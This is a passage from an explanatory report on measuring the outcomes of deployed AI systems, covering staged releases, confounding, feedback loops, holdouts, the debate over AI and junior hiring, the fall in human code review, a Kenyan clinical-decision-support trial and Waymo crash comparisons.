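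The company can check the index by waiting a year and comparing its predictions with what happened. But this tests the index only on versions already used for a year. A new model may affect customers in a way that none of the earlier ones did, so the early measurements are least reliable for the kind of change that most needs checking. The company can sensibly use the index to stop versions that already look bad, while still collecting the slow outcome for the rest.

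### Staged release

In a staged release, a company first gives a new version to a small random share of users and extends it only if the results look acceptable. This reduces the number of people a fault harms during the lag, but doesn't shorten the lag itself.

The table uses the earlier formula for comparing outcomes, applied to the assistant with 1.3 million requests a month and a 2% baseline. Each stage lasts a month, and everyone else stays on the old version. The last column shows the harm from a fault that would affect 1,000 people a month at full release, an increase of 0.077 percentage points over the baseline.

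| Share on the new version | Smallest detectable excess | People the fault harms in that month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35 points | 10 |
| 10% | 0.11 points | 100 |
| 50% | 0.07 points | 500 |

A large fault, one that adds 0.5 points, would harm 6,500 people a month at full release, but the company would probably detect it in the first stage, after it had harmed about 65 people. The smaller fault would probably pass the first two stages and become detectable only in the third, after it had harmed 610 people, which is still far fewer than the 3,000 it would have harmed in three months of full release. But if an organisation moves from 10% straight to everyone, as it might after two good months, it loses its comparison group just before the fault would have become detectable.

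A staged release misses harms that appear only after the last stage. If customers discover the wrong fee only after six months, all three stages will look fine, and the company will have released the version to everyone before the first complaint arrives. Longer stages would help, but if the new version is better than the old one, they would also keep some users on the worse version for longer.

A small first stage can also hide harms that depend on how many others use the system. For example, a trial that gave pricing software to only one of the competing petrol stations in each German town would have missed the rise in margins.

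### Models that change before the results arrive

AI companies now often release a new version before slow outcomes of the last one are available. Anthropic dated its safety report on Claude Fable 5 to 9 June 2026, and *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (9to5Mac, 2026) reports that its successor, Fable 5.1, came out twelve weeks later, on 1 September. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a test of that model, was published on 24 July, and *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (Reuters, 2026) reported the next version less than nine weeks later. Customers don't always switch at once, but at one release every twelve weeks, the hospital system's nine months from threshold to closed investigation would span three releases.

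Replacing an AI system frequently limits the harm from a fault that only one version has. If the fault harms 1,000 people a month and the version lasts two months, it harms 2,000 people in total, even if nobody detects it. If evidence of the fault takes four months to arrive, nobody will detect it in time to act, and the next version may have a fault of its own. Late evidence is still useful when a fault passes from one version to the next, because the fault keeps doing harm.

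To tell these cases apart, an organisation has to record which version produced each output. Otherwise, complaints that arrive in September about replies from June will count against the version in use in September. The organisation might then withdraw a good model, or credit a new one with a fall in complaints that began before its release. It also has to know when a version changed. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before using them. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question.

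## Separating the AI's effect from other causes

Even when an organisation knows which version produced each output, a rise in bad outcomes after a release doesn't show that the release caused it. Suppose a company introduces an AI support assistant in November. In December, 2.3% of the assistant's requests end badly, compared with 2.0% of the requests that human agents handled in October. The assistant may be worse than the agents. But each of the following could produce such a gap even if it is just as good:

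- Parcels often arrive late in December, so the rate may reach 2.3% every year.
- The mix of cases may have changed. If 1% of simple questions and 6% of disputed bills end badly, the overall rate rises from 2.0% to 2.3% when disputes grow from 20% to 26% of requests.
- Agents may use the assistant selectively, keeping the simple questions and passing on the disputes.
- The company may record failures differently. If 2.3% of requests always ended badly but the agents logged only 87% of the failures, their recorded rate was 2.0%. An assistant that logs every failure would then seem to have made things worse.

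In the first three cases, the two groups of requests differ in something besides the assistant that also affects their outcomes, which is called confounding. The company can reduce it by comparing December with the previous December, and disputes with disputes, but only for causes that somebody has thought of and recorded. If agents pass their angriest customers to the assistant and the database has no field for anger, the assistant will still look worse in every category.

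### More data don't remove drift

A larger sample reduces chance variation but not confounding. Suppose the assistant does no harm, but a courier strike raises the baseline by 0.1 percentage points, from 2.0% to 2.1%. The table shows how often a comparison of the two months would yield a significant difference at the 5% level.

| Requests per month | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a false alarm |
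|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.20 points | 8% |
| 100,000 | 0.06 points | 36% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 points | 99.9% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.002 points | almost 100% |

More requests let the company measure the total change more precisely, but that change includes the effect of the strike. If the baseline can drift by 0.1 points in either direction, the company can't establish that the assistant caused a rise of 0.1 points or less, even with unlimited data. At 1.3 million requests a month, such a rise affects up to 1,300 people. The company can check how much the rate moved in months when it changed nothing and ignore changes no larger than that, but then it will also ignore real harms of that size.

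### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Some AI systems also change the outcomes by which the organisation later judges them, which is known as performativity. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician either schedules a follow-up appointment for five days later or discharges the patient without one.

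Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients, 600 of whom would return without a follow-up. Clinicians respond by scheduling follow-ups for 900 of the 1,000, chosen without regard to how ill they are, and each follow-up halves the patient's risk of returning. Then 60 of the 100 patients without a follow-up return, as do 270 of the 900 with one, for a total of 330. The follow-ups don't change the model's accuracy, but if the hospital counts how many flagged patients came back, the model appears to have been right about 33% of them instead of 60%. This is because the count treats the 270 patients whose readmissions were prevented as false alarms.

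An AI code reviewer has the same problem. If a programmer fixes a bug that the reviewer flagged, the bug never causes a crash, and the log contains no evidence that the warning was right.

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Feng and colleagues mention that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom the model had flagged. The model would then look more accurate than it is.

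### Three criteria for an alarm

To avoid these errors, Feng and colleagues monitor what would happen under each treatment. Their model gives every patient two risks, one with a follow-up and one without, and the hospital checks whether each would be right if the patient received that treatment. They compare three criteria for raising an alarm:

1. Average accuracy falls below a threshold. The hospital looks at the share of patients who return among those the model expects to return, and the share who stay well among those it expects to stay well. Staff can easily interpret these figures, but gains in one group of patients can hide losses in another.
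2. Accuracy falls below a threshold in any of several chosen subgroups. This can reveal a decline in one group sooner. But the hospital needs enough data to set a threshold for each group, and it has to correct for testing many groups.
3. The model is overconfident for any kind of patient, meaning that its predicted risk is more extreme than the true risk by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 points, a predicted risk of 80% breaks this rule if the true risk is 75%. This is the strictest criterion and the hardest to interpret, because the alarm may come from a small group for whom the model was never accurate.

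### Weighting patients by their chance of treatment

Clinicians choose which patients to follow up, so the outcomes of those they leave out don't show how flagged patients in general would do without a follow-up. Suppose that 1,000 patients are flagged. Without a follow-up, half of them are frail and have an 80% risk of returning, and the other half have a 40% risk, so the average risk is 60%. Clinicians leave only 50 of the frail patients without a follow-up, but 250 of the others. Of these 300 patients, 140 return (40 frail and 100 others), which is 47% rather than 60%, so the model again looks worse than it is.

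Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by dividing each patient's contribution by the chance of the treatment they received. A frail patient had a 10% chance of going without a follow-up, so counts as ten patients. Each of the other patients had a 50% chance, so counts as two. The weighted number of returns is 40 × 10 + 100 × 2 = 600 out of 1,000, which gives the correct 60%. The race-blind charging study used the same arithmetic to correct for its unequal sampling of documents.

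Weighting cannot help if clinicians follow up on every frail patient, just as it cannot help when sampling has a hard cutoff. Feng and colleagues point out that this problem is more likely with a more accurate model.

The hospital can collect the data in two ways. In the observational version, clinicians decide freely. After introducing the model, the hospital runs a preliminary study to estimate the chances of treatment, and it then has to watch for changes in how clinicians decide. The records must also include every factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome. If clinicians skip the follow-up for patients with family at home and the records don't include that information, the weights will be wrong, and the hospital can't detect the error from the data.

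In the randomised version, the hospital assigns treatments with known probabilities, which don't have to be equal. It then no longer has to assume that the records are complete.

The overconfidence criterion needs no weights in either version. It compares what happened to each patient with the risk the model predicted for the treatment they actually received. With observational data, it still depends on complete records.

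### Which method detected the decline

Feng and colleagues tested CUSUM charts for all three criteria, with observational and randomised data, on up to 4,000 simulated patients. They also tested a naive chart that did not account for the model's effect on treatment. After 500 patients, the true risks rose and the model's predictions became less accurate. Across the twelve settings, they varied the size of the rise, which patients it affected, and whether it applied with or without a follow-up.

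The naive chart gave the fastest alarm when the change affected all patients, but it was among the slowest in other settings. Part of that speed was coincidental, because measured accuracy had already dropped when clinicians began to act on the predictions, before the risks changed.

Among the corrected charts, the overconfidence criterion was consistently the most likely to detect the decline. Its advantage tended to be larger when the decline was small or affected fewer patients. The ranking of the other two criteria depended on how widespread the decline was and whether it matched a subgroup the hospital had chosen in advance.

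Randomised data helped only in some settings. When clinicians chose who got a follow-up, most patients did not get one. Randomisation put more patients in the follow-up group, so the charts detected a decline in that group sooner but took longer to detect one among the other patients.

For this example, Feng and colleagues consider the overconfidence criterion with observational data a reasonable choice. It needs no randomisation or preliminary study, although the hospital may have to recalibrate the model first. But in the simulation, the records contained everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, so the results don't show how well the charts would work if clinicians acted on information missing from the records.

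### Testing whether predictions affect outcomes

An organisation may not know whether its predictions influence outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test it can run before training a model. The organisation gives each case one of two predictions by coin toss, observes the outcomes, and compares the two groups with a standard statistical test. If an expert made the predictions, the outcomes might differ only because the expert had put different kinds of cases in each group. A coin toss assigns predictions regardless of the case, so a difference larger than chance would explain must come from the predictions.

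The paper estimates how many cases each group needs:

N = χ² · [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

Here α₀ and α₁ are the shares of cases with the outcome after each prediction, and χ² is 3.84 for a test at the 5% level. Suppose 10% of borrowers default when a lender labels them safe and 15% when it labels them risky, perhaps because it charges the second group more interest. The formula gives 336 borrowers per group. At that size, the expected difference only just reaches the significance threshold, so the test would miss it about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the lender needs about twice as many borrowers in each group.

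Detecting a small effect requires far more cases. The formula requires about 154,000 cases per group to detect a difference between 2.0% and 2.1%. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of rates that an organisation can't tell apart with the cases it has. In their simulations, even 10,000 cases per group were too few when the two rates were nearly equal. A negative result therefore doesn't prove that predictions have no effect.

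The test also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way. If a "risky" label makes some borrowers default and others more careful, the effects may cancel out. Random predictions can also do harm. One of the paper's examples of performativity is a prediction that determines whether a patient gets palliative or curative care, and it would be unethical to make that choice at random. The test is better suited to low-stakes work, such as deciding which support requests to mark as urgent.

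### Holdouts

The hospital's charts show whether the model's predictions are right, but not whether patients are better off because the hospital uses it. The most direct way to find out is to compare outcomes with a holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old process or gets no AI. A courier strike or the Christmas season affects the holdout as much as everyone else, so its effect largely cancels out of the comparison.

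The size of the smaller group limits what the company can detect. If it keeps 5% of 1.3 million monthly requests with human agents, it can detect an excess as small as about 0.16 points with a month of data, or 0.05 points with a year of data. A larger holdout would detect smaller harms but keep more customers off the assistant.

Comparing a group that has the AI with one that doesn't is reliable only if what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. Suppose customers compete for a fixed number of technician visits and normally wait six days. The company gives half of them an assistant that books visits faster. Those customers now wait five days, and the other half wait seven. The comparison suggests that the assistant saves two days, but the average wait is still six.

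The company can avoid this spillover by assigning whole towns instead of single customers, as long as towns don't share technicians. It then needs many towns for a precise estimate, just as it needs many business clients when each client stays on one version.

A holdout group may also start to use AI, because human agents may draft replies with chatbots and customers may consult one before they write in. Once the company has moved everyone to the assistant and dismissed the agents, it can compare versions of the assistant with each other but not with a service that has no AI.

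Comparing only neighbouring versions can also miss a gradual decline. Suppose each of ten successive versions adds 0.04 percentage points to the rate of bad outcomes. With a million requests per version, each increase is below the detection limit of 0.055 points, but together they add 4,000 bad outcomes per million requests. Keeping a small group on the first version would reveal the decline, if the supplier still offers it.

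### Comparing changes between groups

A company that hasn't randomised who gets the AI can use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in outcomes in a group that got the AI with the change in a group that didn't. Suppose the Dublin office gets the assistant and its rate of bad outcomes rises from 2.0% to 2.3%, while the rate in the Lyon office, which has no assistant, rises from 2.5% to 2.7%. The estimated effect is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 percentage points. The offices can start from different levels because the method uses only the changes.

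The comparison assumes that, without the assistant, both rates would have risen by the same amount (parallel trends). If Dublin sells more Christmas presents and its rate would have risen by 0.3 points anyway, the assistant had no effect. The estimate also depends on whether the company compares the rises in percentage points or in percent. Lyon's rate rose by 8%, and the same percentage rise would have brought Dublin's rate to 2.16%, so the estimated effect would be 0.14 points instead of 0.1. The company can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but something else could still have changed in one office when Dublin started using the assistant.

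In a staggered introduction, a company brings in the AI assistant at different times in different regions and compares the regions that have it with those that don't yet. If four regions get the assistant in January, April, July and October, and bad outcomes rise in each region just after it arrives, a single seasonal cause is unlikely. Ideally, the company chooses the order at random. If managers start with the region that has the most problems, regression to the mean may make the assistant look good. The method also assumes that regions don't react before their turn, for instance by leaving vacancies unfilled because they expect the assistant to do the work.

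Analysts can miss a growing harm if they compare a region that has just started using the AI with regions that already had it. Suppose the assistant adds 0.1 points to a region's rate of bad outcomes in its first quarter there and another 0.1 in each later quarter. Region A starts in the first quarter and Region B in the second. Between those quarters, the rate rises by 0.1 points in both regions, so the estimated effect in Region B is zero. Analysts can avoid this by comparing Region B only with regions that are still waiting for the AI, but after October none are left.

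### The dispute over young workers' jobs

Economists disagree about a case in which nobody kept a holdout. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from the US company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI models could do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81).

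Older workers show no comparable gap, and the gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring, not more people leaving. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that these findings are descriptive and don't estimate AI's causal effect.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, agree that employers are hiring fewer beginners. In their data on 243 million new hires in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, the junior share has fallen to roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. But they argue that remote work is a more likely cause than AI, because it makes beginners harder to train and supervise. The two explanations are hard to separate because many jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home. Across 683 occupations, the rankings by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77.

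Lambert and Schindler estimated how much more the junior share of new hires fell in occupations with higher exposure. The table shows the change in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure.

| Exposure | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Working from home | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Generative AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |

Considered alone, AI seems to matter almost as much as remote work. When the estimate includes both, most of the AI effect disappears.

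Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result when they added the same remote-work measure to their own data. The next table gives their estimates of how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Factors taken into account | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
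| Share of college graduates | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates rose in the months before ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Millet (2026), who consider the AI explanation flawed, are among those who have suggested this rise as an alternative. Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference in the table, although the measure reflects older rate changes that mostly affected the production of goods.

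Education matters much more. With all three factors included, the remaining gap has a standard error of 5.7 points, so it could be due to chance. But the result of adjusting for education is hard to interpret. If the pandemic damaged graduates' skills, leaving education out would overstate AI's effect. If AI replaces knowledge that colleges teach, including education removes part of that effect. There are also few direct comparisons, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. The hospital has the same difficulty when every frail patient gets a follow-up.

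Differences in their data may explain why the two teams disagree about remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as their payroll data allowed, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and define "junior" mainly by position, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues define it by age. A team with both kinds of data on the same workers could test which difference matters.

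The timing of the downturn in young workers' employment doesn't settle whether AI caused it. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, estimates that remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates, and concludes from the timing that AI isn't the main cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* dates the fall in junior hiring to early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and cites a chart by Lambert and Schindler, but Lambert and Schindler describe the same chart as turning down in late 2022.

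In the payroll data, the most and least exposed jobs also followed different trends before ChatGPT. The most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal after the pandemic explains only the first 13 points of that loss. Exposed jobs had returned to their old relative level by November 2022, and they kept losing ground for more than three years afterward.

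Their strongest evidence that AI played a role is that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it more to support their own work. The fall was also steepest in the states that use AI most. Remote work and interest rates don't obviously explain either pattern, but states and occupations that use AI heavily may differ in other ways too.

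Data from outside ADP make the size of the gap less certain. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll records but only 2.2 points in a national survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Part of the discrepancy may come from the Census Bureau's change to how it weights the survey. Some jobs may also have moved to firms outside the ADP sample, in which case the payroll gap would overstate the loss across the economy.

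In Canada, by contrast, the hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI (from 4.0% to 3.3%) than in jobs that AI could more easily replace (from 3.2% to 3.0%), according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Tedeschi (2026) reports in *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market* that US employment has fallen slightly more since 2019 among young people without a degree than among young graduates, although those without a degree are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

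The evidence supports a real decline in junior hiring and suggests that AI may have contributed, but it doesn't support attributing the full 19% to AI. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Lambert and Schindler think employers can solve much of the remote-work problem by training and supervising beginners better, but they expect job losses caused by AI to require more drastic policies.

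Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't would be more direct than comparing occupations. But ADP's records are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which firms use AI. Firms also choose whether to adopt it, and those that do may already have planned to hire fewer beginners. A large employer could avoid this problem by introducing AI in randomly chosen departments and comparing how many beginners each hires. Such a trial would show the effect inside that company, but not whether the beginners it turned away found work elsewhere.

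## Cases in which outputs and outcomes were both measured

Software, medicine and driving each offer a case in which people checked individual pieces of work and also tracked the results. The two kinds of evidence only partly agreed, for reasons that differ by field.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The target was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In early 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026, the average was 44.3, 2.09 times as many.

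AI may not account for all of that increase, because developers chose when to start using the tools. He and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences to compare adopters with coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, put the average increase at 14% and 18%, and neither figure is significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

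Reviewers couldn't keep up with the new volume. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but most of their extra work was approving pull requests without comment.

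The remaining human review gave no sign that AI-written code was much worse. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as created by AI with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The labelled pull requests merged at about the same rate and needed no more rounds of revision, but they received 9% more human comments and took 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. The comparison shows only a correlation, since the company may have applied the label more often to safer changes.

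Data from after the merge support the same conclusion. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so reverts became a slightly smaller share of them. In the week or two after an AI-labelled change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

Weaker review before the merge should let more faulty code through, and so lead to more reverts. The flat rate is therefore some evidence that quality held up. But the number of reverts also depends on what people notice after the merge:

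revert rate = share of changes with a fault × share of those that pass review × share of those that someone notices and reverts

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 changes have a fault. Reviewers stop 60 of them, and programmers later revert 20 of the other 40, so 20 faults stay in the code. If review then gets weaker and stops only 40 of the 100, and programmers again revert 20 of the rest, 40 faults stay in the code. With 3.1 times as many changes, 6.2 times as many faults would remain, but the revert rate would be the same.

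Programmers could plausibly now revert a smaller share of faults, because they know less about code that nobody read and because an AI tool may make it quicker to write a fix than to undo a change. At this company, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. But He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes dealt with faults in the new code or with old ones that developers finally had time to fix.

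The merge rate is even harder to interpret. He et al. call it essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. Even a steady rate would mean little, because the review process that determines what gets merged had changed.

He and colleagues conclude that the data are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but the data can't rule out a small or slow decline. To check whether quality had held steady or reviewers had become less careful, the company could have had experienced engineers review a random sample of merged changes from before and after the switch, spending the same time on each. If they found equally many faults in both groups, the flat revert rate would reflect unchanged quality.

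Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but weighting the data by contributor removed this gap. Among developers the paper calls "fleet operators", who automate more heavily, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. Part of that fall came from a change in which repositories were active, since the rate fell only to 40% in repositories active throughout. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help in open-source projects closed without explicit review.

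The evidence on maintenance is mixed. He and colleagues cite one study of open-source projects in which an AI coding tool increased speed but caused a lasting loss of quality, and another in which programmers had to rewrite agent-written code more often. They also cite a controlled experiment that found no disadvantage when later developers worked on code written with AI help. These studies examine the code and its maintenance. Production failures, such as outages that customers notice, would be a more direct outcome, but He and colleagues had no data on them.

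### More code without more users

Even working code may have little effect on anyone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They estimate that AI tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to the code) by 40%, and that the cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

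The gain shrank at each later stage of production. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% increase in coding led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Developers therefore made more than twice as many commits per release as before. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total use across four marketplaces.

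Their explanation is that people still have to do the slow parts of the work, such as deciding what to build and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple production formula with this elasticity, where AI and human effort count equally, output rises by 24% if only the AI's contribution grows, to 2.8 times its old level. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by no more than 26%.

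Downloads could have stayed flat even if the new code was sound, because people may not have needed it and have limited time to spend on apps. Download figures also miss any value in software that companies build for their own staff, since it never reaches an app store. The result is mainly a reason to be careful with aggregate output statistics, because a manager would have seen output almost triple by counting commits but rise by less than a third by counting releases.

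The two software studies also don't establish the value of the added code. He and colleagues show that the company's additional pull requests were larger than before and included many new features, which is evidence against padding. But they say their checks don't establish the code's value, which would require data on what the company's customers did with it.

### Better notes in Kenyan clinics

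Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu. Clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most of its patients. Its tool AI Consult, built on GPT-4o, reads what the officer types during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The officer decides whether to follow the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Doctors' ratings of individual visits indicated 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the AI tool. The study was not fully independent because OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, was a partner.

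*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later randomised trial, measured both ratings and patient outcomes. It compared 52 clinical officers given an almost identical tool with 51 who worked without it. The trial randomised officers instead of patients because an officer could not realistically switch between working with and without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts. The team also included Penda staff, but most members worked at research institutes and universities.

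The table gives the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the measured event was more common with the tool, and a 95% interval that includes 1 means chance could explain the difference.

| Measure | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
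| Death or hospitalisation | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |

The ratings, which cover 2,000 visits, clearly favour the tool, but its effect on outcomes is uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more.

In the raw counts, failures were slightly more common with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). The odds ratio shows the opposite because it takes the clinic and the officer into account. Randomising officers had left the two groups unevenly spread over the clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the group with the tool and 24 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585.

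If treatment fails more often at some clinics, this uneven mix alone can shift the raw rates, as the mix of simple questions and disputed bills did for the support assistant. Separate estimates for each clinic favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each estimate was very uncertain.

Reviewing individual outputs also revealed problems that the totals could not show. An expert panel read 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. The panel judged the officer's decision on whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases, so the larger problem may have been how officers responded to it.

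### Why fewer errors may not show in patients

The better ratings could be correct even though the outcome was unclear. Most patients at a primary-care clinic recover within two weeks, whether or not the officer makes a mistake. Others get worse despite good care, or because they can't afford the medicine. An error can affect the trial's main outcome only if it changes what happens to the patient within the 14 days of follow-up.

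With about 4,700 patients per group and a baseline failure rate of 2%, the formula for comparing outcomes gives a smallest detectable change of about 0.8 percentage points. For a change to be detectable, the tool would have had to prevent around 40% of all treatment failures. The table shows how many patients a trial would need if the tool prevented 16% of the failures caused by diagnostic errors, the same percentage by which rated errors fell in the earlier study.

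| Share of failures that diagnostic errors cause | Failure rate with the tool | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1.68% | 30,000 |
| A quarter | 1.92% | 480,000 |

These numbers are optimistic, because patients who see the same officer tend to have similar outcomes. Deaths and hospitalisations are rarer still. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in them, and they decided not to extend their own trial.

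Detecting a change in ratings takes far fewer cases because good and bad ratings are both common. If half of the notes contain an appropriate diagnosis without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.74 corresponds to 63.5% with it. A comparison of 1,000 notes per group can detect a change of about 6 points.

A less favourable explanation is that the experts rated written notes, and a tool that comments on notes may improve the writing more than the treatment. Officers with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly or to start treating high blood pressure, which fits this explanation, but these comparisons were imprecise, and the one on antibiotics covered only 315 feverish patients. Across the whole trial, patients whose officers had the tool spent an average of $0.15 less on antibiotics, compared with a model cost of $0.04 per patient. The lower spending suggests that at least some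 prescriptions changed.

Conditions at the clinics may have made an effect harder to find. Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them feedback, which left fewer errors for the tool to prevent. Officers in both groups worked side by side and could share what they had learned from the tool.

A single case can show a benefit that such a trial would miss. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, listened to an infant's chest and heard a sign of a congenital heart defect. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. Njeri credits the tool and said she would have missed the sign on any other day. This isn't proof, since nobody knows what she would have done without the tool. But even if she is right, the child might have seemed well for the next 14 days, and the trial would then have counted no failure whether or not she had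 caught the defect.

Neither the ratings nor the outcomes covered what happened after two weeks, and those later results matter most for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. They also can't show whether officers lose skills as they come to rely on the tool, a risk that Agweyu and colleagues raise. The trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care, for whom an error could be most serious.

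### Fewer crashes per mile

Driving produces clearer outcomes than a clinic visit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in four cities and found that the taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

The researchers had to make the crash reports comparable, because self-driving companies were required to report incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, whereas people report only about half of their crashes to the police. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the rest. They kept 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles. Of these, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, over about 50 million miles. Because there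 were so few crashes, the estimated reduction has a range of roughly 59% to 75% from chance alone. Different judgements about which crashes to keep could also change the estimate.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now covers many more miles. It uses methods from peer-reviewed papers by company researchers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The methods adjust the human crash rate for where in each city the taxis drive and for unreported injury crashes, but not for the time of day, because nobody has the necessary data on human driving.

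| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | – | 95% fewer |
| Result for Austin | 4% more crashes of the kind people report | 84% fewer crashes with an injury |

The close agreement on injury crashes supports Waymo's methods, but both analyses use the same crash reports, which Waymo must file by law, and the same mileage data, which it publishes voluntarily. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because no others publish their mileage. The Austin results differ partly because the analyses measure different kinds of crash, and IIHS had relatively little data there.

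### Driving past school buses

In Austin, Waymo's taxis repeatedly broke a Texas law that requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a sign that swings out from the side) extended. According to the recall report that Waymo later filed, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the taxis would stop or slow down for a bus but sometimes drive on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

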